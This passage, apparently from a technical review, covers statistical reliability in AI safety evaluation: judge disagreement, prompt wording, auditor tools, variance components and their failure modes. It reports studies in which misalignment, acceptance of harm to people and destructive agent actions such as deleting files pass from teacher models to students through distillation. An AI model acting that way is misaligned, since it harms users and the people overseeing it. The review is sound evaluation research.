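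With a single judge, M and MJ cannot be separated, and the analysis reports their sum as variance between models. In a nested experiment with one judge, the base-model component also includes any interaction between base model and judge. With a single run, MPJ cannot be separated from E, because a judge's consistent quirk about one response looks the same as a label it gave by chance.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* used three repeats to measure how consistent the judges were, but this check nearly failed. The service that passed requests to the judges had stored its earlier replies, and 99.8 percent of the repeated requests initially returned an identical stored reply. Analyzing those replies would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

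In the study, nine judges scored the quality of 42 systems' answers from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversation tasks, two systems scored by one judge on 30 questions must differ by at least 0.63 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With 80 questions the threshold falls to 0.54, and the published variances imply that unlimited questions would only lower it to about 0.47. By the same calculation, adding a second judge on the original 30 questions would lower it to about 0.49, as would using 300 questions with one judge.

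The *generalizability coefficient* gives the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between systems:

σ²(M) / (σ²(M) + error variance)

Reliability reached at most 0.60 on MT-Bench with one judge and unlimited questions. This limit rose to 0.80 when the study counted only the six current judges, leaving out an outdated one, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate. Judges also agreed much more when they picked the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, and the limit was then 0.99. However, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first.

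Five open-weight judge models disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them. Running the same judge through another provider produced at most 5 percent of the disagreement found between different judges, so it is a poor substitute for adding a second judge. Judges' favouritism towards their own model families explained less than 5 percent of the system-by-judge variance.

These figures come from quality ratings, and safety labels may behave differently. Adding judges makes a score more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. On a summarization test, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with human experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

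### How much judges disagree about safety

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied a crossed analysis to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four commercial models answered 36 prompts, which gave 141 usable responses. Three judges labelled each response safe or unsafe under several wordings of the instructions. About 94 percent of the labels were "safe", and most of the disagreement was over the few borderline cases.

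| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in a category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

These are shares of the variance of the average, so they depend on the size of the test. Using ten times as many items would shrink the two item terms to a tenth but leave the judge term unchanged, so the standard error would fall by only about a fifth. Doubling the number of judges would reduce the standard error by about as much.

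Messing treats each pair of prompt and response as one item, so the tested model is not a separate factor. If a judge is harsher on one of the four models, that harshness is counted in the item-by-judge interaction. The 43.8 percent share for judges matters when someone compares a score with a fixed safety threshold. Differences between judges mostly cancel when the same judges label both models' responses, and the table can't show how much of the remaining disagreement would change the models' ranking. The analysis uses a fixed set of responses, so the shares don't include variation from sampling new responses or training new models.

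Judges are formally a fixed factor because evaluators usually choose them deliberately. However, the standard error formula divides the judge variance by the number of judges, as if they were a random sample. The resulting intervals also account for the variation from choosing new judges, which makes them too wide for a fixed panel. In simulations with a fixed panel, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value 99 to 100 percent of the time.

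With three judges, the estimate of how much judges in general differ is also very rough. The three terms that involve judges add up to 73 percent. This total ranged from 68 to 83 percent when Messing left out one judge at a time, so no single judge caused the result, but three other judges could have disagreed much more or much less.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

Changing the judge's instructions can change a safety score as much as changing the model. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Half asked the judge to assess each claim in a response separately, and half asked for one overall verdict. Half of each group also addressed the judge as an experienced safety expert, which made four types with three wordings each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used every version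 to label the same set of responses, which six models had given to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench.

Across 12 versions of the instructions, the share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge labelled harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, a difference of 24.2 points. Rewording the instructions without changing their type moved the share by 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's share moved by only 2.1 points across all 12 versions.

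A crossed analysis of the 72 published rates (12 versions of the instructions for each of six models) gives a standard deviation of 8.8 points between models, 4.0 points between versions, and 3.6 points for the interaction between them. When two models are given the same version, the overall effect of that version cancels but the interaction doesn't, so the choice of wording gives the difference between their rates a standard deviation of about 5 points. This figure is an average, and it overstates the problem for models like GPT-4.1 whose rates hardly change between versions.

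The ranking of some models changed as a result. With one wording of the claim-by-claim instructions, GLM-5 had a harmful rate of 7.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 5.8 percent. With one wording that asked for an overall verdict, the rates were 15.0 percent for GLM-5 and 16.8 percent for Sonnet. Sonnet was the only judge, so we can't know whether it labelled its own responses differently from those of other models. Zhang also didn't collect human labels, so the study can't show which version of the instructions is most accurate.

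Copyright requests seem to cause most of the variation. They make up a quarter of the test, and the harmful rate on them varied by 39.6 points between versions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Whether a paraphrased song lyric is harmful depends on the standard the judge applies, so scores on a benchmark without copyright requests would probably vary much less.

A supplementary test with three judges shows how an incomplete design can mislead. Zhang gave GLM-5 the third wording of every type and divided the other wordings between Sonnet and MiniMax M2. GLM-5 labelled 14.2 percent of responses harmful on average, less than the 17.0 percent that Sonnet labelled harmful with the same wordings in the main experiment. GLM-5 was therefore more lenient than Sonnet, but it looks like the strictest judge in the supplementary test because Sonnet and MiniMax used other wordings,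 with which they labelled only 7.9 and 8.6 percent harmful.

Even with fixed instructions, a judge can label the same response differently from one run to the next. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, evaluation software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software doesn't set a temperature for its judge, so the judge runs at the provider's default of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, some responses near the pass/fail boundary changed label up to about half the time. At temperature zero, one or two of seven borderline responses still changed label.

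These are worst cases, and this kind of noise averages out over many prompts. If the judge's verdicts on 6 percent of the responses in a 400-prompt test were coin tosses, they would add a standard deviation of only 0.6 points to the score. The noise matters much more when a single verdict decides whether a model passes.

### The 150 models under a second judge

When Chang and colleagues relabelled the same responses with a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, the recipe's share of the variance fell from 51 to 23 percent, while the base model's share rose from 31 to 49 percent and the fine-tuning seed's from 18 to 28 percent.

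The base model's share is about 1.7 times the seed's with either judge, so the change looks like a drop in the recipe component alone. If the other two components stayed the same, the recipe component would have fallen from 12.25 to about 3.5 squared points. This could be explained by a recipe-by-judge interaction, in which WildGuard, the main judge, makes more mistakes on models trained with certain recipes.

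The outlying recipe, made from the top 3 percent of documents, probably explains why WildGuard's shares differ from Qwen3Guard's. Without it, WildGuard's shares are about 28, 45 and 27 percent, close to Qwen3Guard's. If Qwen3Guard gives this recipe a score similar to the other recipes', much of the apparent recipe effect under WildGuard came from the judge.

WildGuard makes enough mistakes for this to be possible. In an audit of 383 responses, weighted to represent the full set, human labellers counted 30 percent as compliance and WildGuard counted 55 percent. The humans agreed with only 53 percent of WildGuard's compliance labels. In an earlier audit, Qwen3Guard was right in about 60 percent of the cases where the two judges disagreed.

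The audit included only about 16 responses per recipe, too few to show whether these mistakes depend on the recipe. The humans confirmed between 1 and 89 percent of WildGuard's compliance labels, depending on the recipe, but chance alone could easily produce such a range (p = 0.32). Chang and colleagues corrected the average scores using one factor for each source of prompts, the same for every recipe. This correction could not remove a recipe-by-judge interaction, which may be why it hardly changed the shares.

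The 95 percent interval for the recipe's share is 13 to 72 percent with WildGuard and 4 to 37 percent with Qwen3Guard. The overlap between these intervals does not show whether the shares differ, because both judges labelled the same responses. Testing that would require an interval for the difference itself, which Chang and colleagues did not calculate.

Their main finding, that models from different pretraining runs fail on different prompts, depends much less on the judge. Among the 12 models trained with the main recipe, vulnerability profiles correlated less between different base models than between copies of one base model. The difference in correlation was 0.173 with WildGuard as the judge and 0.147 with Qwen3Guard.

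### Audits with a third model

In some evaluations, the prompts also vary. A model called the auditor questions the tested model over several turns, and a judge grades the conversation. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) checked two such tools, their own SimpleAudit and Anthropic's open-source Petri. They used eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and legal questions, with Qwen3.5 models of several sizes as auditor, tested model and judge. They ran each combination ten times. The tested models included normal versions and versions modified to stop refusing.

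The SimpleAudit paper measured each factor's influence with partial η², which is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. Partial η² was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These figures don't have to add up to 1 because each has its own denominator. The three factors account for roughly 39, 14 and 12 percent of the total variation, and more than a third is unexplained.

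Gautam and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect the tested model. But their analysis has no interaction terms, so the unexplained third includes any tendency of an auditor or judge to treat some models differently. They saw such an effect with GPT-5 as the auditor, which pushed even the normal models towards failure, and the differences between them nearly disappeared. The tested models and the local auditors and judges were all Qwen models, so those tests could not show whether a Qwen judge is more lenient with its own family.

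They also checked how many runs the scores take to settle. For normal models, the score from a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average on a 0–100 scale. The average of nine runs was 0.9 points away, so they concluded that ten runs determine the score to within about one point.

This conclusion is too optimistic, because the nine runs are also part of the ten-run average. If nine runs are drawn from the ten without replacement, this overlap alone would reduce the typical distance by a factor of 9, from 8.3 to 0.9 points. A typical distance of 8.3 points for one run implies a standard deviation of about 11 points between runs, if they follow a normal distribution. The ten-run average then has a standard error of 11 / √10 = 3.5 points, and the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of about 5 points. Some of the differences that Gautam and colleagues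 want to detect are no larger than that.

Petri's "concerning" score passed the same checks. Modified models scored worse than their normal versions in more than 99 percent of comparisons between single runs. Differences between the tested models again accounted for most of the variation, and the auditor and judge contributed a little. The score appeared stable after ten runs, but this result comes from the test with the overlap problem.

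However, only about a third of Petri's 38 default scores usefully distinguished the models. Gautam and colleagues wanted to know whether at least one score would pass, so their result doesn't show that Petri's scores are reliable in general.

### Learning from incomplete results

Evaluation results rarely include every combination of model, test and judge. Sometimes the missing combinations don't matter much, because the available ones overlap. In the following invented example, two models solve tasks using two scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions).

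| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | not tested | 60% |

Model A scores 40 percent with scaffold 1 and 50 percent with scaffold 2, while model B scores 60 percent with scaffold 2. If scaffold 2 adds 10 points for both models, we would expect B to score 50 percent with scaffold 1. Without A's result on scaffold 2, we couldn't tell whether the 20-point difference between the other two results came from the model, the scaffold or both. Even with all three results, someone would have to run B with scaffold 1 to find out whether scaffold 2 helps both models equally.

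*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses overlaps like this to analyse 29,923 task attempts by 54 models with 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. Nine models appear on every benchmark. One scaffold appears on eight benchmarks and another connects the ninth to the rest, so shared models and scaffolds link all the results.

On some benchmarks, very few models ran with both scaffolds. The programming benchmark USACO had 14 combinations of 13 models and two scaffolds, so only one model ran with both. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of 24 models did. Those three cases provide almost all the evidence these two benchmarks can offer on their own about the effect of changing scaffolds.

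The model-by-scaffold interaction plays the same role here as the model-by-judge interaction in a safety test. The generalizability coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark for ranking complete systems (a model with its scaffold), but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Unlimited tasks would raise the coefficients for models by at most 0.10, because adding tasks does not measure how a model would perform with another scaffold.

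These benchmarks measure capability, but incomplete safety results have the same structure. If one laboratory tests only descendants of Llama with judge 1 and another tests only descendants of Qwen with judge 2, no analysis of these results can separate the effect of lineage from the effect of the judge. If each laboratory also tested a few of the other's models with its own judge, their results could be combined.

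### Pooling sparse groups

Even when the results are connected, many groups contain only one or two models. A hierarchical model handles this by *partial pooling*, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, especially if the group has little data. For a group with n observations, the estimate is

w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average, where w = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within) / n)

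Suppose models trained on a recipe have an average non-refusal rate of 50 percent, and the only tested fine-tuned version of one base model scored 58 percent. With the base-model and fine-tuning variances of the 150 models, w = 7.29 / (7.29 + 4.41) = 0.62. The best estimate for this base model is 50 + 0.62 × 8 = 55 percent. If ten fine-tuned versions had averaged 58 percent, w would be 0.94 and the estimate 57.5 percent.

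In practice, the variances are unknown as well. A Bayesian analysis assigns each unknown quantity a probability distribution, called a *prior*, before seeing the data, then updates it with the results. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute developed HiBayES, a software framework for applying hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluations with few data points. These models avoid negative variance estimates because their priors give negative values zero probability. Their final intervals also include the uncertainty about the variances.

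But the prior can't replace missing data. With only two base models, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation of their averages runs from about 0.45 to 32 times the observed value, so the prior largely determines the model's estimate of that variation. If the results split into disconnected parts, as in the example with the two laboratories, the model will still produce an estimate for each lineage, but as Hardy and colleagues point out, the data do not support comparisons between such parts. Anyone using a hierarchical model should repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors to check whether the answer changes.

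### What a variance share means on the logistic scale

When each result is a yes or no, hierarchical models usually work with log-odds instead of percentages:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The model adds up the effects of the base model, prompt, judge and other factors in log-odds, then converts the total to a probability, so its predictions always stay between 0 and 100 percent. The same change in log-odds can be large or small in percentage points, depending on the starting rate. An increase of 0.5 raises a compliance rate of 50 percent to 62 percent, but a rate of 5 percent to only 8 percent.

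The scale can change which model seems most affected. The table compares the wordings of the judge's instructions that gave the lowest and highest average harmful rates in Zhang's experiment.

| Tested model | Lowest-rate wording | Highest-rate wording | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.8% | 17.0 | 1.71 |
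| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 23.0% | 14.7 | 1.19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% | 13.6 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.0 | 0.51 |

DeepSeek changes most in percentage points, but Claude Sonnet changes most in log-odds. The four models with large changes also look more alike in log-odds, so part of the interaction between model and wording exists only on the percentage scale. For the same reason, a variance share calculated from average scores can't be compared directly with one from a logistic model.

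The noise term also works differently in a logistic model, which treats each yes or no as the result of a hidden continuous score. The random part of that score has a variance of π²/3, about 3.29, which is fixed by convention to set the unit of the scale rather than estimated from the data. Hardy and colleagues use this variance for everything specific to one combination of task, model and scaffold, because repeated attempts at the same combination were too rare to separate a consistent effect from chance.

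Suppose the variance in log-odds is 0.64 between base models and 0.25 between fine-tuning runs. The base model accounts for 72 percent of the variance due to training, but only 15 percent if the total includes the fixed 3.29. Both figures are correct, but the 15 percent describes single responses, where chance dominates. Averaging over thousands of responses removes nearly all of that chance variation.

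Because the noise term in a logistic model is fixed, adding prompt effects increases the other variance components. In an ordinary analysis, it would reduce the unexplained variance and leave the other components about the same. If prompts have a variance of 4, a logistic model that ignores them would estimate the base-model variance at about 0.27 instead of 0.64. Two studies of identical models can therefore report different variances just because only one included prompt effects.

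Evaluators can avoid these difficulties by converting the results back to percentages. They can use the fitted model to simulate many new base models and fine-tuning runs, calculate each one's average compliance rate on the prompts of interest, and report how much those rates vary.

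## Assumptions the designs need and how they fail

The nested analysis of the 150 models treats every score as a sum of separate effects from the data recipe, the base model, the fine-tuning run and sampling noise. This only works if the effects don't depend on each other, each model descends from a single parent, and the models in the sample resemble the ones we want to draw conclusions about. Language models often break these assumptions. When they do, the estimated components are sometimes wrong, and more data of the same kind makes the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

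### Earlier training can change what later training does

Suppose one base model is 3 points safer than another after one kind of fine-tuning. If the effects are additive, it should also be 3 points safer after any other kind, apart from chance.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a clear exception. They took an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, trained on 49 billion tokens, and continued its pretraining in six separate branches. Each branch was trained on another 500 million tokens, about 1 percent of the earlier total, from a single source: ordinary web text, web text chosen by another filter, writing about norms for AI models, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios with unsafe draft responses and critiques of those responses.

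All six branches then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 example conversations, some of which taught refusal. They next received identical preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. The preference data rewarded helpfulness and did not target refusal. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests, averaged over three benchmarks and three seeds. It includes a version that skipped the extra 500 million tokens.

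| Last pretraining data | Refusals after supervised fine-tuning | Refusals after preference training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 89.5% | 57.3% | 32.2 points |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 64.2% | 24.0 points |
| Nothing added | 87.6% | 49.8% | 37.8 points |

The safety branch refused 1.3 points less often than the web branch before preference training, but 6.9 points more often afterwards. The variance between the two branches' averages rose from about 1 squared point to 24, although both received the same preference training. Converting the percentages to another scale would not restore additivity, because two models that start with equal scores and end with different ones have fallen by different amounts on any scale.

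The six branches were not perfectly matched before preference training. Lu and colleagues found no significant difference between the safety branch and any other after supervised fine-tuning, but a comparison with only three seeds can easily miss a small difference. Their test of all six branches together gave F = 3.3 (p ≈ 0.04). After preference training, F rose to 16.4. The safety branch then refused significantly more than every branch except the one trained on synthetic educational text, which had gained partial protection.

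The order of the training data also mattered. Two further branches were trained on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. On average, refusal fell 21 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and 36 points in the branch trained on it first. The difference between the web and safety branches also appeared when reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task replaced preference training. Both branches learned the task about equally well, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch.

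In the main comparison, the researchers repeated only the later training and the evaluation across three seeds. They continued pretraining once on each kind of text, so another run on the same safety text might give more or less protection. Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the effect reappeared when they shortened the safety text to a single pass and when they started from a different model, Pythia-1B. The safety branch kept a general tendency to refuse, since it also turned down more harmless requests.

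The effect may be much smaller in longer training runs. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens after 504 billion tokens of pretraining, the difference in losses was 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.5 between seeds, so it could have been zero. After 4 trillion tokens it was about 0.5 points. The added data's share of training seems to matter more than its amount, because at the early checkpoint 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect and 5 million had almost none. A developer who uses selected data for the last 1 percent of a very long run might still see a large effect, but the experiment did not test this.

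In a nested experiment with only one fine-tuning recipe, the base-model variance component includes any interaction between the base model and that recipe. The estimate is right for that recipe but can be too high or too low for another. To separate the base model's effect from the interaction, researchers need to fine-tune every base model with at least two recipes and repeat each combination.

Chang and colleagues ran a small, partial check on additivity by replacing the safety data for three base models. Sharing a base model raised the correlation between vulnerability profiles by 0.175 with the original safety data and 0.178 with the new data, so the base model mattered about equally in both cases. The check is only partial because a base model could have equally strong effects with both sets of safety data and still fail on different prompts with each.

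### Models with several parents

A nested design assigns every model to one parent, but a merged model has two or more, because merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on the public platform Hugging Face and found that merges were considerably rarer than other derivatives. They excluded merges from their analysis of family resemblance so that each family would form a tree.

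Merges can still break the nesting within a popular family. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) sorted 143 models from the Qwen2.5-7B family into fine-tuned models, merged models and a remainder that included models with incomplete records. All of them trace back to one base model, so they are all nested within it. But a merged model inherits from several fine-tuning runs, so it isn't nested within any one of them.

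If a half-and-half merge inherited half of each parent's deviation from the average, grouping it with only one parent's descendants would make shared ancestry look less important than it is. The merge would resemble the rest of its group less than expected, and it would also resemble the other parent's descendants outside the group.

A merged model's safety does not seem to be a simple weighted average of its parents' safety. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes earlier work by Hammoud and colleagues in which one misaligned parent could dominate the merged model's safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their own base models in varying proportions. Scores on the ToxiGen safety test fell as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base model's own score. A statistical model can divide the effect among the parents in proportion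 to their weights in the merge, but these results suggest that this would be a rough approximation. Anyone who only wants to estimate the components can leave out merged models.

Distillation, in which a student model learns from text that a teacher model wrote, creates a line of inheritance that a family tree of weights does not show. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code until it became misaligned, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10 percent of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of students with well-behaved teachers.

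In further tests with preferences for animals, the trait passed to the student only if teacher and student started from the same or closely matched weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to the adapters used in fine-tuning. If number sequences were typical of distillation data, distillation would mainly pass traits between models that were already related.

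Ordinary text can carry a tendency much further. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people in pursuit of a goal, and another to avoid it. Both versions then answered the same reasoning and knowledge questions, which were unrelated to safety. They kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly and trained student models on the answers. The table shows how often two of these student models avoided harm in a test of management decisions.

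| Student | Harm-avoiding teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 points |

The teachers themselves differed by 31.4 points, so most of the difference carried over to the students, even though Granite comes from another developer, IBM. Mistral teachers had a weaker effect, with almost none in Granite. Tang and Yen also found no consistent effect on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, so a teacher may influence decisions of this kind more than refusals of harmful requests.

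For these four scores, a nested analysis that ignores the teacher gives a negative estimate for the base-model variance component, although a variance can't be negative. The mean square is 26 between the two students and 330 between the versions of each student, so the estimate is (26 − 330) / 2 = −152 squared points. If we treat the teacher as a second factor crossed with the students, the mean square for the remaining variation falls from 330 to 4.5, and the estimate becomes (26 − 4.5) / 2, or about 11. This is a possible value for a variance, but it is very imprecise because it comes from only two students.

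If every base model has one student from each of c teachers, ignoring the teachers lowers the estimated base-model component by σ²(teacher) / c. If each base model has its own teacher, the analysis counts the teacher's effect as the base model's, which raises the estimate by σ²(teacher). Where several base models share a teacher, an analyst who knows which teacher each student had can correct both errors.

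Often nobody outside the developer knows how a model was made. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67 percent of the models on Hugging Face had a model card, the page that describes this. Similar behaviour is a poor substitute for records. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same failure in several descendants does not prove that they inherited it, because the failures may have another common cause. Establishing how the descendants acquired the failure requires provenance records and separate tests of each one.

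### Public models are not a random sample

Treating models as a random effect assumes they are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the scores, we have no reason to expect any one model to score higher than another. Runs that differ only in their seed meet this condition by design, but models that people chose to publish and researchers chose to test usually don't.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, started with about 2,700 derivatives of four small base models on Hugging Face and used a keyword filter to reduce these to about 1,300. A language model then rated each model's documentation, and the researchers picked a varied set by hand from the best documented. They deliberately included models trained on harmful data and models with their refusals removed. Their main study covers 14 models from two lineages, and they state that the selection favours documented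 models and is not a random sample.

The results depend heavily on which models are in the panel. Eight of them are Llama-3.2-1B and seven of its descendants. Compared with Meta's instruction-tuned version, their safety scores ranged from 17.5 points worse to 6.2 points better, with an average loss of 4.9 points and a variance of 58. Llama-3.2-1B, which had no instruction tuning, had the largest loss. Without it, the average loss falls to 3.1 points and the variance to 37.

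Some evidence suggests that an ancestor model should not be grouped with its descendants. Laufer and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent, which suggests that people tend to change models in similar directions. However, they compared descriptions such as licence and language, not safety.

Choosing models for variety makes the estimated variance too high. Requiring good documentation may make it too low, if careful developers produce similar models, but we can't tell without testing undocumented ones. A panel like Han and Takahashi's is useful for finding what can go wrong with public models. To estimate a variance component, a researcher should list the population and then draw models from it at random, perhaps separately for each base model. If the claim is about the models people use, popular ones should have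 a higher chance of selection.

Controlled experiments have the same problem at higher levels. DataDecide's developers chose its 25 data recipes, and Chang and colleagues' 150 models all went through similar post-training. The estimated recipe component describes recipes like these and may be wrong for another developer's data.

### Some lineages vary more than others

The usual analysis assumes that fine-tuning runs vary equally for every base model, so it averages their variance over all base models. In practice, the variance can differ between lineages and between stages of training. Fraser and colleagues found that scores varied more after fine-tuning than before. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which students were trained on the harmless-looking work of a teacher that tended to choose destructive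 actions, such as deleting files. On average, the students chose a destructive action first in 35.5 percent of cases, compared with 1.2 percent for the original model. But the results for the three seeds ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent, which implies a standard deviation of about 26 points.

The seed may not explain all of that spread. Dang and colleagues filtered the training examples for signs of destructive behaviour, which left 64, 245 and 127 of 400 examples for the three seeds. The students therefore differed in the amount of training data as well as in the seed.

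Averaging the variance across lineages is misleading when some lineages vary much more than others. Suppose fine-tuning runs have a standard deviation of 1 point in lineage A and 5 points in lineage B. The average variance is (1 + 25) / 2 = 13, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.6 points, far too high for A and too low for B. If both lineages have the same number of runs, the standard error for the difference between their averages is still correct, because the errors in the two variances cancel.

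Pooling the variances of A and B gives the wrong standard error when both the variances and the numbers of runs differ. If A's variance is 1 and B's is 25, ten runs from A and two from B give a pooled variance of (9 × 1 + 1 × 25) / 10 = 3.4, which is close to A's variance because most of the runs are from A. The standard error of the difference is then √(3.4 × (1/10 + 1/2)) = 1.4 points, but the correct value is √(1/10 + 25/2) = 3.5 points. With ten runs from B and two from A, the pooled standard error would be too large.

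Testing for unequal variance requires more runs than most studies have. With three seeds in each group, the difference is statistically significant only if one standard deviation is more than six times the other. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the standard deviation of the lost refusals was 0.8 points for the web branch and 0.1 points for the safety branch. These rounded figures differ by a factor of eight, but the difference would not be significant if the smaller value were 0.14 before rounding.

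Planning for unequal variance is safer than testing for it. Researchers can give every lineage the same number of runs and, as Lu and colleagues did, compare averages with Welch's t-test, which uses each group's own variance. For a claim about a single lineage, they should report that lineage's own standard deviation, even if it comes from only a few runs.

### Neighbouring checkpoints repeat much of the same information

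Each checkpoint continues from the one before, so a run that scores unusually high at one checkpoint will probably do so at the next. Statisticians call this *serial correlation*.

Suppose a run's score moves around a stable level with a standard deviation of 2 points. Neighbouring checkpoints correlate at ρ = 0.8, checkpoints two steps apart at 0.8² = 0.64, and so on. The variance of the average of n checkpoints is

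(σ² / n) × (1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n) × ρᵏ), with k running from 1 to n − 1

For five checkpoints, the factor in brackets is 3.62, so the standard error of their average is 1.7 points. Five independent checkpoints would give 2 / √5 = 0.9 points. The five provide about as much information as 1.4 independent checkpoints. Saving ten times as many checkpoints over the same stretch of training would still leave the standard error at about 1.7 points, because the new ones would be even more alike.

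An analyst who estimated the standard error from the data would get an even smaller figure. Correlated scores lie close together, so the variance among the five scores would be about 1.4 squared points on average instead of 4. The estimated standard error would therefore be about 0.5 points, less than a third of the true value.

In a nested analysis, serial correlation makes the estimated checkpoint component too low and the run component too high. The correlated movement between checkpoints would alone give the run averages a variance of 2.9 squared points, but the analysis would subtract only 1.4 / 5 = 0.3. The remaining 2.6 squared points would look like an effect of the training seed, even if the seed made no difference to the run's long-term level.

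An estimate of the correlation between checkpoints from a single short run tends to be too low. With five independent checkpoints, the usual estimate averages −0.2 instead of zero, and subtracting a trend lowers it further. Researchers can pool the estimate over many runs, or avoid the problem by reducing each run to one number, such as its final checkpoint's score. The standard error then depends on the number of runs.

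### Too few lineages, and estimates below zero

The top-level variance component is the hardest to estimate because each new unit requires a whole new lineage. The table applies the variances from the 150-model grid to a smaller experiment with one data recipe and two fine-tuning runs per base model. The right-hand column gives the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation of the base models' averages, as a multiple of the observed value. Both columns assume normal distributions.

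| Base models | Chance of a negative base-model component | Interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 0.45 to 32 times |
| 3 | 19% | 0.52 to 6.3 times |
| 5 | 9% | 0.60 to 2.9 times |
| 10 | 2% | 0.69 to 1.8 times |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 0.78 to 1.4 times |

A negative estimate is unsurprising with two or three base models, even though base models do differ in the grid, but with ten it would be a warning that something else is wrong. The student models in Tang and Yen show one possible cause. When fine-tuned versions of the same base model differ systematically because of their teachers or data, the estimate can be negative no matter how many base models the experiment includes. An analyst who gets a negative estimate should therefore first look for a factor that the design repeats within every base model.

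If the design is sound, the negative value should be reported as it is. The experiment on Chang and colleagues' main recipe had three base models and four fine-tuning runs of each. In experiments of that size, replacing negative values with zero would give an average estimated variance between base models of about 0.45 squared points, even if the base models were identical.

To calculate a standard error, the analyst needs a usable estimate of the variance between base models, and the best source is often a larger experiment with similar models. In the full grid, for example, the base-model mean square has 50 degrees of freedom because it combines 25 recipes, whereas a single recipe provides only two. Using the larger experiment's estimate assumes that base models vary equally in both experiments. That assumption is also uncertain, but it is usually better than assuming that base models don't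 vary at all.

### Percentages near zero leave little room for differences

An analysis of percentages treats a change from 1 to 3 percent as equal to a change from 50 to 52 percent. A standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds between base models is about 12 percentage points when the average compliance rate is 50 percent, but only 0.25 points when it is 0.5 percent. A study of plain harmful requests that well-trained models nearly always refuse will therefore find small variance components, which are little help in predicting how much the same models would differ on jailbreaks that work half the time.

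The scale can also make variances look unequal and, as with the wordings of the judge's instructions, create apparent interactions.

After preference training, Lu and colleagues' models trained on 4 trillion tokens refused at least 99.7 percent of the requests in AdvBench, in both the web and the safety branch. With scores this close to the maximum, the benchmark could hardly have revealed a difference. On the other two benchmarks, where scores were further from the maximum, the safety branch refused 70 percent of harmful requests on BeaverTails and 81 percent on XSTest, compared with 71 and 85 percent for the web branch. The safety text gave no visible advantage there either, so the upper limit of the scale does not explain why the effect vanished.

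Researchers can check for this problem by plotting each lineage's standard deviation against its average. If the standard deviation shrinks as the average approaches 0 or 100 percent, a logistic model of the individual responses is more suitable than an analysis of average percentages. Converting the averages to log-odds does not work for any model with no failures, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The choice of scale matters less with harder prompts, which produce rates nearer 50 percent.

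### Wrong components and wide intervals

Most of these failures bias the components, and the direction of the bias depends on how the assumption fails.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the components |
|---|---|
| Base models respond differently to the same later training | The base-model component is right only for the fine-tuning recipe in the experiment |
| The same teachers train students from every base model | Base-model component too low, fine-tuning component too high |
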